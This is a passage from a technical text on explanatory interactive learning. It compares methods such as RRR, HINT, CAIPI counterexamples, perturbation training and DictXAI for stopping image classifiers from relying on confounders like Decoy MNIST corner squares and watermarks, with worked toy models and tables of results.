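| 10 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 90% | 90% |

As $\lambda_1$ grows further, $w_s$ tends to 0 and $w_c$ to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, the value it would reach if there were no square. The penalty reverses gradient starvation because the square can no longer remove the error, and the error that remains again produces a gradient that increases the digit cue's weight.

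The square moves the score by $2|w_s|$ and the digit cue moves it by $|w_c|$, so the predicted label follows the digit cue whenever $2|w_s| < |w_c|$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the square moves the score by 0.53 and the digit cue by 1.6. Accuracy with random squares has already reached its maximum of 90%, but the square still affects the predicted probabilities. The label indicated by the digit cue has probability 0.89 when the square agrees with it and 0.75 when it doesn't.

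With more than two classes, summing over the classes can hide a network's dependence on the square. Suppose that a network is almost certain that an image shows a 3, and that brightening the square raises the score for 7 exactly as much as it lowers the score for 1. The two effects cancel in the sum, so the penalty is zero, although a large enough change in the square's shade could make 7 the highest score.

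### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers normally choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by comparing accuracy on validation images. This fails when those images contain the same confounder as the training images. In the two-weight model, a developer using such images would choose $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, which scores 100% on them, and reject the two values that make the model follow the digit.

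Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty term have roughly the same magnitude. With ten classes, an untrained network that gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ per image. If the squared gradients in the mask add up to about 0.002 per image, $\lambda_1$ should be about 1,000, the value they used in most of their experiments. Being off by a factor of ten had little effect on accuracy. Far larger values made the cross-entropy negligible next to the penalty, and the network did no better than guessing.

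The rule's main advantage is that it needs no decorrelated images. But the evidence for it is that the balanced range had the highest test accuracy in the experiments that introduced it, and it may not hold for other networks and data. Friedrich and colleagues instead tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the best test accuracy, which was 10 for Decoy MNIST and 100 for the clothing images. A developer without a decorrelated test set cannot do this. However, RRR was the least sensitive to the choice of value of all the methods Friedrich and colleagues compared.

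### Squares, flowers and coloured corners

With masks marking the squares, the two-layer network's accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose from 55% to about 96%, matching its accuracy on plain MNIST. Schramowski and colleagues repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST with corner squares. A network of the same type scored 48% without corrections and 85% with RRR. Its training accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, as expected if the network had been using the squares to get some of the training answers right.

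Ross and colleagues also ran a test on tables of numbers instead of images. They joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. An ordinary network scored 92% on average, and 81% when the flower columns were missing from the test data. Networks trained with a penalty for relying on those columns scored almost the same with and without them. This test is closer to Pfungst's procedure than measuring accuracy on Decoy MNIST, because it compares the same network with and without the cue.

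Both tests used a mask for every training example, but fewer may be enough. Masks over the corners of about 1,000 of the small coloured images, 5% of the training set, made the network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When Ross and colleagues included the annotated images in every batch, 50 masks were enough. The training set had about 20,000 images and each batch contained 256, so 50 annotated images scattered at random would have averaged less than one per batch.

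The network switched gradually, using a mixture of both rules over a wide range of penalties and numbers of masks. A developer who stops in that range has a network that still partly relies on the corners.

Masks can also reduce the number of labelled images that a network needs. When Ross and colleagues marked every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, instead of the almost 10,000 it needed without masks. But those masks show where the answer is, which is much more information than a person provides by crossing out a single confounder.

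### Searching for other rules without masks

Ross and colleagues also proposed a way to use the penalty when nobody knows which region is wrong. Their method, "find-another-explanation", trains a series of networks and penalises each one for relying on the pixels that mattered most to the earlier ones.

1. Train a network without masks.
2. Compute its input gradients on every training image, and mark each pixel whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest in that image. This typically marks 2% to 5% of the pixels.
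3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked pixels.
4. Add the new network's most important pixels to the masks and repeat.

The search ends when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then inspects the networks and chooses the one with the best reasons.

On the coloured images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored accuracy to the level reached on plain MNIST, without hand-drawn masks. In later repetitions the gradients followed the strokes of the digits more evenly, but by the last one the networks had begun to use the squares again in some images. A much stronger penalty made the results erratic.

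The procedure cannot distinguish a right reason from a wrong one. Its second network used the digits because the first had relied on the squares. If the first had relied on the strokes, the penalty would have pushed the second towards the squares. In Decoy MNIST the test squares are random, so test accuracy shows which network is better. In practice, a person has to choose by looking at explanations, with the difficulties that the dog-breed study found. The method's advantage is that this person can compare several networks and use their disagreements to decide which images to inspect.

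### Penalising a different explanation

RRR penalises input gradients, but other explainers can replace them. Friedrich and colleagues compared three such variants with the original, including their running times on Decoy MNIST.

| Method | What training makes small inside the mask | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | Sensitivity of the log-probabilities to each pixel | 492 s |
| RRR-G | Grad-CAM map of a late layer | 291 s |
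| RBR | Input gradient times the pixel's influence on training | 1,009 s |
| CDEP | Contribution of the whole region to the scores | 451 s |

**RRR-G** moves the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. It exists in two forms. Schramowski and colleagues kept the original formula but replaced the pixel $x_{nd}$ with the layer's activation $h_{nd}$. Friedrich and colleagues penalise the normalised Grad-CAM map itself:

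$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_n \big(M_n \cdot \text{norm}(\text{GradCAM}(x_n))\big)^2,$$

where $M_n$ is the mask. The difference matters when the Grad-CAM map is blank at a square that decided the answer, as in the constructed example where the square turned a 7 into a 3. The penalty on the map is then zero, whereas the formula with $h_{nd}$ squares the gradients and therefore also penalises negative evidence.

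**RBR**, short for "right for better reasons", is a method by Shao and colleagues from 2021. It uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the trained network. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters determines what the network learns from an image. Differentiating that gradient with respect to a pixel shows how strongly the pixel affects the learning. In the simplified form that Friedrich and colleagues give, RBR multiplies this influence $I_{nd}$ by the input gradient $G_{nd}$:

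$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_n\sum_d \big(M_{nd}\, I_{nd}\, G_{nd}\big)^2 .$$

RBR's penalty is largest for pixels that affect both the current output and what the network learns next. According to Friedrich and colleagues, Shao's team reported that RBR converged faster and gave better explanations than RRR. When Friedrich's team tested RBR, however, training was ten to thirteen times slower than ordinary training, and they had to cap the penalty to keep the gradients from growing out of control.

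**CDEP**, contextual decomposition explanation penalization, comes from a 2020 paper by Rieger and colleagues. It measures how much a region contributes to the output rather than how sensitive the output is to it. Contextual decomposition passes through the network layer by layer and splits the class scores into two parts,

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x),$$

where $\beta$ comes from the marked region and $\gamma$ from everything else. If the region should count for nothing, the penalty is the absolute size of $\beta$. In the two-weight model, $\beta = w_s s$, so the penalty is $2|w_s|$ for every image, however confident the prediction. Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP raised accuracy almost as much with masks over arbitrary pixels as with correct ones, which makes it doubtful that the gain comes from the person's feedback.

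All four methods require the confounder to occupy a region of the image that can be marked. RR-ClArC, a later related method, handles confounders that are not confined to a region by penalising the model's sensitivity to a direction in the activations of an inner layer.

### Leaf discs and the gel beneath them

In their sugar beet study, Schramowski and colleagues tested RRR-G on an accidental confounder, the gel on which the leaf discs lay. They trained one network on hyperspectral images and another on ordinary colour images, with masks over everything except the leaf. The figures are balanced accuracies, the average of accuracy on healthy and infected discs, so guessing gives 50%.

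| Test images | No correction | RRR-G |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background filled with its average value | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background filled with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

The two rows with a replaced background matter most. The unrevised hyperspectral network fell to chance with one filling, while the revised network stayed far above chance. On the original images, the correction lowered the score by four points, as one would expect if the unrevised network had relied on the gel for some of its answers.

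Even so, the revised network lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have used the gel to some extent, or the flat filling may have disturbed it in other ways. The choice of filling made a difference of 31 points for the unrevised network. The average background colour may have done less damage because it preserves something of the gel's appearance.

After the correction, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted only leaf tissue, often the small diseased spots that the network had ignored. These maps are weaker evidence than the results with replaced backgrounds, because training had directly penalised Grad-CAM activity outside the leaf.

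No setting that the researchers tried made the network completely ignore the background in the colour images. They attribute this to the limited information about the leaf in these images. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths beyond the visible range, which an ordinary colour image doesn't record. Penalising attention to the wrong region works better when the data contain relevant features that are predictive enough for the network to use instead.

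Schramowski and colleagues also studied the source tag in PASCAL VOC, using a standard type of network and five of the twenty classes. The unrevised network's maps highlighted the tag on horse pictures. After training with RRR and masks marking the tag, the maps no longer highlighted it, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The paper reports no test with the tag removed or pasted onto other pictures, so the maps are the only evidence that the network relied on the tag and then stopped.

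### Flat at the training images, steep between them

The penalty measures slopes only at the training images, so a network can have zero slope at all of them and still give different answers for different squares.

A small change to the two-weight model shows this. Let a unit $u$ clip the square's value $s$ to the range from $-1$ to 1, and let the score be $z = 3u + c$. In training, $s$ is always 2 or $-2$, both outside this range, so a small change to $s$ does not change $u$, and the penalty is exactly zero for any $\lambda_1$. But $u$ is still 1 for one kind of square and $-1$ for the other. The square moves the score by 3 and the digit cue $c$ moves it by 1, so the square determines the prediction, and accuracy with random squares is 50%.

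An ordinary network can build such a unit from two ReLUs:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(s+1) - \text{ReLU}(s-1) - 1.$$

On Decoy MNIST, a network could use the decoy squares for all ten digits and still avoid the gradient penalty. The training squares have only ten shades, 25 apart, so the network's output could stay flat around each shade and change steeply in between. The recovery to 96% accuracy suggests that this did not happen to any great extent. Such steep changes need large weights, which weight decay discourages, but the penalty itself does not rule them out.

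Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, turned this into a general objection. They analysed a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that lets one calculate which curve best fits a set of points. Each point has two features, the second of which is the shortcut, and the fit must have zero slope in the shortcut's direction at every training point. According to their theorem, shifting the shortcut by $\delta$ still changes the fitted function by an amount that grows with

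$$\delta\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where $\alpha/\beta$ (here two parameters of the prior distribution) is large for functions that bend over short distances and small for smooth ones. The change becomes negligible only if the function is very smooth. The proof uses approximations, for example that $\delta$ is small compared with the distance to any training point, so the result explains the problem better than it measures it.

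In practice, a developer cannot smooth a neural network in the shortcut's direction alone. Weight decay smooths the network's response to everything, including the features it should use. Heo and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane, with the gradient penalty and no weight decay. The decision boundary had the right direction at each training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

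Integrated gradients from a baseline of $s = 0$ would detect the clipped unit, because the path crosses its steep part. In theory, then, an explainer that covers more than the input's immediate neighbourhood should do better. But when Heo and colleagues penalised integrated gradients on a difficult set of digit images, accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary input gradients.

### Training on altered squares

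Heo and colleagues propose to change the marked pixels by more than a tiny amount and require the network to keep giving the right answer. Ross and colleagues had decided against simulating such changes because someone has to define what changes are sensible for each kind of data. The new loss for one image is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ \ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),\,y\big),$$

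where $m$ is the mask, $\epsilon\odot m$ is a change confined to the marked pixels, $\kappa$ limits its size, and $\alpha$ now sets the weight of the added term. Training looks for the change that hurts the network most and then reduces the damage.

With the clipped unit, an image where $y = 1$, $s = 2$ and $c = 1$ has a score of 4 and a loss of about 0.02. If $\kappa$ is at least 3, the search can lower $s$ to $-1$, which reduces the score to $-2$ and raises the loss to about 2.1. Minimising this loss strongly favours reducing the unit's weight. If $\kappa$ is only 0.5, $s$ stays above 1, the unit's output doesn't change, and the method misses the dependence just as the gradient penalty does.

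Searching all possible changes exactly is usually too expensive, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- averaging the loss over random noise in the masked region;
- projected gradient descent (PGD), which looks for a harmful change in seven steps but may miss the worst one;
- interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a range that is certain to contain every class score for all allowed changes, and trains the network for the worst combination. It works poorly for large networks.

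These methods have trouble with large masks. Suppose that each of $D$ irrelevant pixels equals the label exactly, and that one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Heo and colleagues prove that a linear model trained with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant pixels gives them a combined weight of

$$\frac{D}{D+K}.$$

With $K = 10$, a 16-pixel square would receive 62% of the total weight, and a confounder covering half of an MNIST image (392 pixels) would receive 98%. Averaging that many pixels cancels most of their noise, so the average still reveals the label.

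Heo and colleagues therefore combined perturbations with the gradient penalty. They used a version of Decoy MNIST that places each digit beside a coloured area, which fills half of the image and reveals the label in training. Earlier work had found all methods equally good on the usual version. They also used the leaf discs, with the background replaced by an average value, and photographs from six ImageNet classes, with masks over irrelevant regions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which for the leaf discs is the accuracy on whichever class the network handled worse.

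| Training | Digits with half-image decoy | Leaf discs | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet, noise in irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.1 | 54.8 | 96.4 | 87.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 68.2 | 88.3 | 82.2 |
| Perturbations (PGD) | 67.6 | 78.5 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| Both | 96.9 | 76.7 | 94.6 | 93.8 |

The ImageNet results support the claim about smoothing. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy by eight points on unaltered photographs, and noise in the irrelevant region still lowered it by another six. With both methods, noise changed accuracy by less than one point. On the leaf discs, adding the gradient penalty to PGD brought no improvement, but adding it to IBP raised accuracy from 73.8% to 80.1%.

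Measurements on the digit images suggest that the combination worked so well there because each method reduced the sensitivity to the decoy that the other had left. The gradient penalty had made the network almost insensitive to the decoy, but also much less sensitive to the digit, so sensitivity to the decoy was still 26% of sensitivity to the digit. With IBP this ratio was 5%, but the absolute sensitivity to the decoy was thousands of times higher than with the gradient penalty.

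These results are no reason to abandon RRR for the original corner square, since the 16-pixel mask is small and accuracy recovers fully. They matter more for backgrounds and other large regions. Perturbation training is also slower. On a set of skin photographs, PGD took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty and 7 times for the two together.

The new method also has more settings to choose, including $\kappa$. On the half-image digits, PGD alone scored 19.1% with $\kappa = 0.1$ and 74.6% with $\kappa = 2$. Heo and colleagues selected their digit models using validation images in which the decoy no longer matched the digit. A developer whose validation images all contain the confounder cannot select models this way.

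## Rewarding the right region and training on corrected images

The penalties in the previous section discourage a network from relying on regions a person has marked as irrelevant. A developer can also reward the network for relying on a region a person has marked as relevant, or leave the loss unchanged and add corrected images to the training set.

### Matching the map to the digit

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, introduced a reward method called human importance-aware network tuning (HINT). In the version that Friedrich and colleagues use for XIL, the mask $M_n$ has a 1 for every pixel of the digit and a 0 everywhere else. Training adds the term

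$$L_{\text{exp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\text{norm}(\text{GradCAM}(x_n)) - M_n\big)^2,$$

with the squared differences added up over the pixels. The term is zero when the Grad-CAM map highlights the whole digit and nothing else. Training with it on Decoy MNIST took 286 seconds, compared with 492 for RRR.

Selvaraju and colleagues designed HINT for models that answer questions about photographs or write captions for them. Such a model may say that bananas are yellow because of the wording of the question alone, whether or not the bananas in the picture are ripe. No mask over the photograph could mark this wrong reason, because it lies in the question, so it is more natural to correct the model by pointing to the bananas.

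The human data came from people who saw a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. Attention maps of this kind existed for 40,554 pairs of images and questions, about 6% of the dataset. HINT compares them with the network in three steps:

1. An object detector proposes regions of the photograph. Each region $k$ gets a human score $s_k = E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}})$, where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average human attention inside and outside it.
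2. The region's importance to the network, $\alpha^k$, is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features.
3. The loss adds up the differences for all pairs of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people:

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in S}\big|\alpha^{r'}-\alpha^{r}\big| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}.$$

$S$ is the set of misranked pairs, $r$ is the region that people rank higher, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers. If people give the bananas 0.8 and the fruit stand 0.3, while the network's values are 0.2 and 0.7, the pair adds 0.5 to the loss. It adds nothing once the network's value for the bananas is higher than its value for the stand. Selvaraju and colleagues compare only the order because human scores lie between 0 and 1 and derivatives have no fixed scale. They always use the correct answer's score, even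 when the model's answer is wrong, because it is hard to define good evidence for a wrong answer.

HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73% on a dataset whose common answers change between training and test. For example, "tennis" might be the most frequent answer to questions about sports in training, and "volleyball" in the test. Applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights, which determine how much each region contributes to the network's summary of the photograph, left accuracy at 39.37%. The paper's explanation is that later layers can ignore this summary. When regions were hidden one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. As the first premise of XIL would suggest, correcting a map that describes the decision poorly did not improve accuracy.

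However, *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports that HINT and a related method were within 0.3% as accurate with image regions irrelevant to the question as with relevant ones. The improvement may therefore not have come from people's knowledge of where to look. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, correct masks seemed to help more than arbitrary ones. On Decoy MNIST, HINT gained 17.7 points with correct masks and 4.1 with arbitrary ones, though the second figure varied greatly between runs.

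### Why rewarding the digit leaves the square available

In the two-weight model of the corner square, the ranking loss can be zero while the square still determines every answer. Let $w_s = 1.0$ and $w_c = 1.1$. The loss is zero because the score is more sensitive to the digit cue than to the square, which is the right order. But the square's value is 2 or $-2$ and the digit cue's is 1 or $-1$, so the square moves the score by 2.0 and the digit cue moves it by only 1.1.

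The squared-error version is stricter. Its mask has a 0 at the corner, so highlighting the corner increases the loss. But the square has only 16 pixels, so fully highlighting it adds only 16 to the loss. If the strokes of a digit cover 120 pixels, a map that misses all of them adds 120. The square adds nothing when the Grad-CAM map is blank there, and the map can be blank even at a square that decided the answer if the square counts as negative evidence. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a reward cannot guarantee that a network avoids a confounder. In their test on clothing images with corner squares, HINT did not improve accuracy over training without correction.

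Right reasons are also harder to mark than wrong ones. A person can cross out the square without knowing how to tell digits apart, but a mask for HINT has to include everything that should count. Friedrich and colleagues marked the pixels of the digit. The gaps on the left side of a 3 help distinguish it from an 8, but they are black pixels outside the mask, so the loss discourages the network from using them. The loss also pushes the network to emphasize every stroke pixel equally, although some parts of a digit are more informative than others.

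### Counterexamples

Teso and Kersting took a different approach in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, where they introduced a method called CAIPI. The name comes from the caipirinha, a drink made with limes, because the method's usual explainer is LIME. For a 7 with a corner square of shade 80, it works as follows:

1. The person marks the components to which LIME has wrongly given a non-zero weight, here the square. The marked components form the correction $\mathcal{C}$.
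2. For each marked component, the software makes $c$ copies of the image and changes only that component. It can fill the component with random values, with a chosen alternative value, or with the same component from another training image of the class.
3. The copies keep the label 7 and join the training set, which still contains the original. One correction adds $c\cdot|\mathcal{C}|$ images.
4. The software retrains the classifier.

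The procedure needs no gradients, so it works with any classifier that learns from labelled images. Any explainer can replace LIME, because the explanation only has to show the person what to mark.

The choice of filling affects whether the model stops relying on the confounder. In Decoy MNIST, the same corner of another 7 contains either a square of shade 80 or only black, so copying it never produces a 7 with another digit's shade. In the two-weight model, an empty corner corresponds to $s = 0$. Training on such copies makes the model learn the digit cue, but the square still predicts the class perfectly whenever it is present, so $w_s$ keeps growing. The model would be right 90% of the time without squares and 50% of the time with random ones. Similarly, deleting the source tag from horse pictures provides no example of a tagged picture without a horse, such as the Ferrari.

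Teso and Kersting explain the effect of counterexamples with a linear classifier that must give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side of its boundary. Suppose two copies of an image with $y = 1$ and $c = 1$ have squares of 2 and $-2$, and both score exactly 1. Then

$$2w_s + w_c = -2w_s + w_c,$$

which is possible only if $w_s = 0$. Copies that score above 1 have no such effect, so Teso and Kersting suggest that it may be more efficient to make only the copies that would change the current classifier.

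Counterexamples also penalize reliance on the square's shade that the gradient penalty can miss, since the gradient penalty covers only small changes around each training shade. If a network classifies a counterexample showing a 7 with a square of shade 180 as a 3, the error increases the ordinary loss.

### The first tests

On the decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, the gradient penalty had raised accuracy from 48% to 85%. Teso and Kersting reached 82% with one counterexample per training image. They also tried three and five per image, and accuracy with more counterexamples exceeded that of the gradient penalty. Using five per image made the training set six times its original size.

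Teso and Kersting also tested CAIPI on the small coloured images in which a corner rule and a top-row rule always agree. The classifiers were support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. CAIPI recoloured wrongly highlighted pixels in every way that fitted the label. The type of machine that tends to spread its weights over many features hardly responded. It could use both rules at once, and they conclude that it was not constrained enough. The type that favours few non-zero weights relied more on the top-row rule by default, but moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections supported that rule.

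The network that Ross and colleagues trained on these images relied more on the corners. Which rule is easier to learn and the effect of a correction therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

### How many copies are enough

The two-weight model can show why CAIPI needs many corrections. This is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the training images each get one copy with a random square. The square agrees with the label in all the originals and in half of the copies, so overall it agrees at the rate

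$$\frac{1+q/2}{1+q}.$$

The digit cue is right in 90% of the originals and 90% of the copies. After training, the model follows whichever cue is more reliable. The digit cue wins when

$$1+\frac{q}{2} < 0.9\,(1+q), \qquad\text{that is, when } q > 0.25.$$

At the weights that minimise the loss, the square moves the score by $\ln(1+2/q)$ and the digit cue moves it by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

| Copies per original, $q$ | Square agrees with label | Square moves the score by | Accuracy with random squares |
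|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 2.4 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 2.0 | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 1.1 | 90% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.3 | 90% |

In a training set of 60,000 images, $q = 0.25$ means 15,000 corrections. With ten classes the threshold would be 0.125, or 7,500 corrections, because a random shade matches the label only one time in ten. These numbers depend on the assumed 90% reliability of the digit cue, but counterexamples also needed more corrections than any other method in the tests by Friedrich and colleagues, while RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the square. A developer can strengthen a penalty so that a few masks have a large effect, but each corrected copy is only one image among thousands.

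Correcting only 5% of the images and making five copies of each also gives $q = 0.25$, but these copies repeat the same few digits, and a network with very many parameters might memorise them. Giving each copy the other class's square instead of a random one also reduces the number of corrections needed, because it lowers the agreement rate to $1/(1+q)$ and the threshold to about 0.11. For text, Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022), in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, propose a constructive alternative to CAIPI's altered copies and report that it needs fewer queries to reach high accuracy.

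Adding more random copies weakens the square's influence but never removes it, because the original images stay in the training set and still reward the model for using the square. Even with five copies per image, the square still shifts the model's confidence.

Marking only part of the square causes a more serious problem. Suppose the square in the model has a top half, $s_1 = y$, and a bottom half, $s_2 = y$, and the person marks only the top half. The copies randomise $s_1$, but $s_2$ still equals the label in every original and every copy. The bottom half therefore predicts the label perfectly for any value of $q$, so adding more copies does not help.

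Friedrich and colleagues tested this with masks over half of each square. With these masks, counterexamples raised accuracy by 6.7 points instead of 20 on the digits, and by 3.4 points instead of 29.4 on clothing. Half masks made almost no difference to RRR on the digits. One possible reason is that a convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors to both halves, so a penalty on one half also weakens its response to the other. Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining counterexamples with a method that changes the loss.

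### What the filling can teach

An altered image can contain new clues. If the software gives each of the 16 pixels its own random shade, the squares are speckled in the copies but uniform in the originals. A network could learn to classify by shade when the square is uniform and by the strokes when it is speckled. This rule fits every original and every copy, whatever $q$ is, but fails on test images, where the squares are uniform but their shades are random. Using one random shade for the whole square avoids the problem. Separate noise in each pixel also averages out over a large region, as Heo and colleagues showed for perturbation training.

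The filling can itself become a confounder. If a developer blurs the source tag in every tagged horse picture, the blur appears only on horses and predicts the class as well as the tag did. Blurring the same corner in pictures of other classes would prevent this.

The alteration must also leave the label correct. If a mask accidentally covers the top stroke of a 7, randomising that region can leave an image that looks like a 1 but is labelled 7, and training on it teaches the network a mistake. Image generators can produce more realistic alterations than noise or blur, but their output must meet the same condition.

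### Taking the watermark out of the training data

CAIPI keeps the confounded originals. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, remove the confounder from the training images themselves. Their method, DictXAI, uses a dictionary of small image patterns $d_j$, such as pieces of pen strokes. It describes an image $x$ as a weighted sum of a few of them by finding the weights $\alpha_j$ that minimise

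$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_j d_j - x\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\alpha_j|.$$

The first part keeps the sum close to the image, and the second pushes most of the weights to zero. DictXAI adds back whatever the sum leaves out, so the image doesn't change. An explainer such as LRP then assigns the network's output to the patterns instead of the pixels. Subtracting $\alpha_j d_j$ removes a pattern from the image. Where a stroke crosses a watermark, this can remove the watermark and keep the stroke, whereas painting over the pixels would remove both.

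Schnake and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 MNIST digits. They added a watermark to every 6 in the training set: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying positions, or a small signature in the bottom right corner. They trained five networks for each type of watermark and learned a dictionary of 400 patterns from the watermarked images. They then ranked the patterns by how much of their attribution fell on the watermark and subtracted the highest-ranking ones from every training image. In the decorrelated test set, 20% of the images had a watermark, regardless of the digit.

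After further training on the cleaned images, the networks came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of reference networks trained on images without the stripe, dotted line or signature. About 18% of the test images were watermarked digits other than 6, so a network that classified every watermarked image as a 6 would have fallen much further short. The best results required removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns, or 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels when the researchers instead removed pixels chosen by LRP.

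The other methods in the comparison show the risks of filling. Removing pixels or square patches left grey areas with sharp edges, and removing wave-like components distorted the whole digit. The networks retrained on the distorted digits had noisy attribution maps, which suggests they had begun to respond to the distortions. Several methods did not improve on the original networks for the stripe and the dotted line. DictXAI left only a faint trace of the watermark, and it was the only method after which the maps showed no visible reliance on the watermark.

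The accuracy figures are good evidence that the networks had largely stopped relying on the watermark, but the experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. Schnake and colleagues used a perfect mask of the watermark to select which patterns to remove, so they didn't have to discover the confounder or recognise it among the patterns. They also needed the decorrelated test set to find the best amount to remove.

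It is also unclear how they retrained the networks. According to the main text, they trained new networks from scratch, but according to the supplementary notes, they continued training the original ones for ten epochs on cleaned images from a watermarked test set. The difference matters in the two-weight model because, if $s = 0$ in every cleaned image, the training signal for $w_s$ is also zero and any existing weight on the square stays the same. Only the digit cue's weight grows, up to 2.2. A model that starts with $w_s = 1.0$ would then follow the digit, since the square moves the score by only 2.0, but one that starts with $w_s = 1.5$ would still follow the square.

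Real networks share weights between features, so further training may weaken their response to the watermark even when no image contains it. But if the reference networks also started from networks trained on watermarked images, they may still rely on the watermark somewhat. If the networks trained on cleaned images matched them, that would then show that the cleaned images were nearly as good as images that had never had a watermark, but not that the networks ignored the watermark completely.

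## Whether the revised network has stopped using the confounder

A researcher who reports that training removed a confounder may mean any of three things:

- The network's accuracy recovers on a decorrelated test set.
- Attribution maps no longer highlight the confounder.
- Changing the confounder no longer changes the network's output, meaning both its answer and its probabilities.

A classifier shows Clever Hans behaviour when changing the confounder alone changes its prediction. Recovered accuracy and explanation maps that are blank over the confounder are only indirect evidence that the prediction would stay the same. In their comparison of six XIL methods, Friedrich and colleagues measure accuracy and examine maps, but they don't test whether repainting a confounding square changes the prediction.

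### The WR score

To avoid judging every map by eye, Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score, or WR score. It is the share of the confounder's pixels that a map highlights:

$$\text{WR}(x,M) = \frac{\sum_p M_p\; b_\alpha\big(\text{norm}^+(E)_p\big)}{\sum_p M_p}.$$

$E$ is the map for image $x$, and the mask $M$ has a 1 for each pixel of the confounder. The function $\text{norm}^+$ sets negative values to zero and scales the others to lie between 0 and 1. Then $b_\alpha$ sets every value above the threshold $\alpha$ to 1 and every other value to 0. Friedrich and colleagues suggest using the average pixel value across all maps in the test set as $\alpha$.

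Suppose that after scaling, 4 of the square's 16 pixels have the value 0.6, 4 have 0.3 and 8 have 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, 8 pixels count as highlighted and the WR score is 50%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, all 16 count and the score is 100%.

The score can also fall when the unscaled values at the square stay the same. If further training doubles the map's highest value, which lies on a stroke of the digit, scaling halves the values at the square to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With $\alpha$ still at 0.2, the WR score drops to 25%. The score also does not detect a square that decides the answer by counting against a class, because $\text{norm}^+$ discards negative values.

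### Why none of the three guarantees another

Four simple classifiers are enough to show this. Two of them are versions of the two-weight model from earlier sections.

| Classifier | Accuracy recovers | Map is blank at the square | Output is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight model with a moderate gradient penalty ($\lambda_1 = 1$) | Yes | No | No |
| Model with a clipped unit, flat at every training image | No | Yes, by input gradients | No |
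| Network that answers "3" to every image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network that uses only the strokes, seen through a coarse Grad-CAM map | Yes | No | Yes |

In the two-weight model, the square no longer determines any answer but still shifts the probabilities. In the model with the clipped unit, the square determines every answer. The output of the network that always answers "3" does not depend on the square or any other part of the input.

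The coarse map is a practical problem in the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues. Their network has two convolutional layers with 5 by 5 detectors. With the usual 2 by 2 pooling between the layers, each cell of the second layer responds to an area of 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. A cell in the corner therefore responds to nearby strokes as well as to the square, but Grad-CAM displays its value in the corner.

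If a network's output stays the same when the squares change, its accuracy must be the same whether or not the squares match the labels. Testing a network on new images of both kinds would therefore help show whether it still uses the squares or has merely learned the task badly.

### Six methods on the corner squares

Friedrich and colleagues used each method to train the same network, with a correct mask for every image. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs. The test images have random squares, except in the top row.

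| Training | Digits, test | Clothing, training | Clothing, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without squares | 98.8 | 98.7 | 89.1 |
| No correction | 78.9 | 99.5 | 58.3 |
| RRR (penalty on input gradients) | 98.8 | 98.7 | 89.4 |
| RRR-G (penalty on Grad-CAM) | 97.4 | 90.2 | 78.6 |
| RBR (penalty using influence functions) | 99.1 | 96.6 | 87.6 |
| CDEP (penalty on the region's contribution) | 97.1 | 89.8 | 76.7 |
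| HINT (reward for the right region) | 96.6 | 99.0 | 58.2 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 99.1 | 87.7 |

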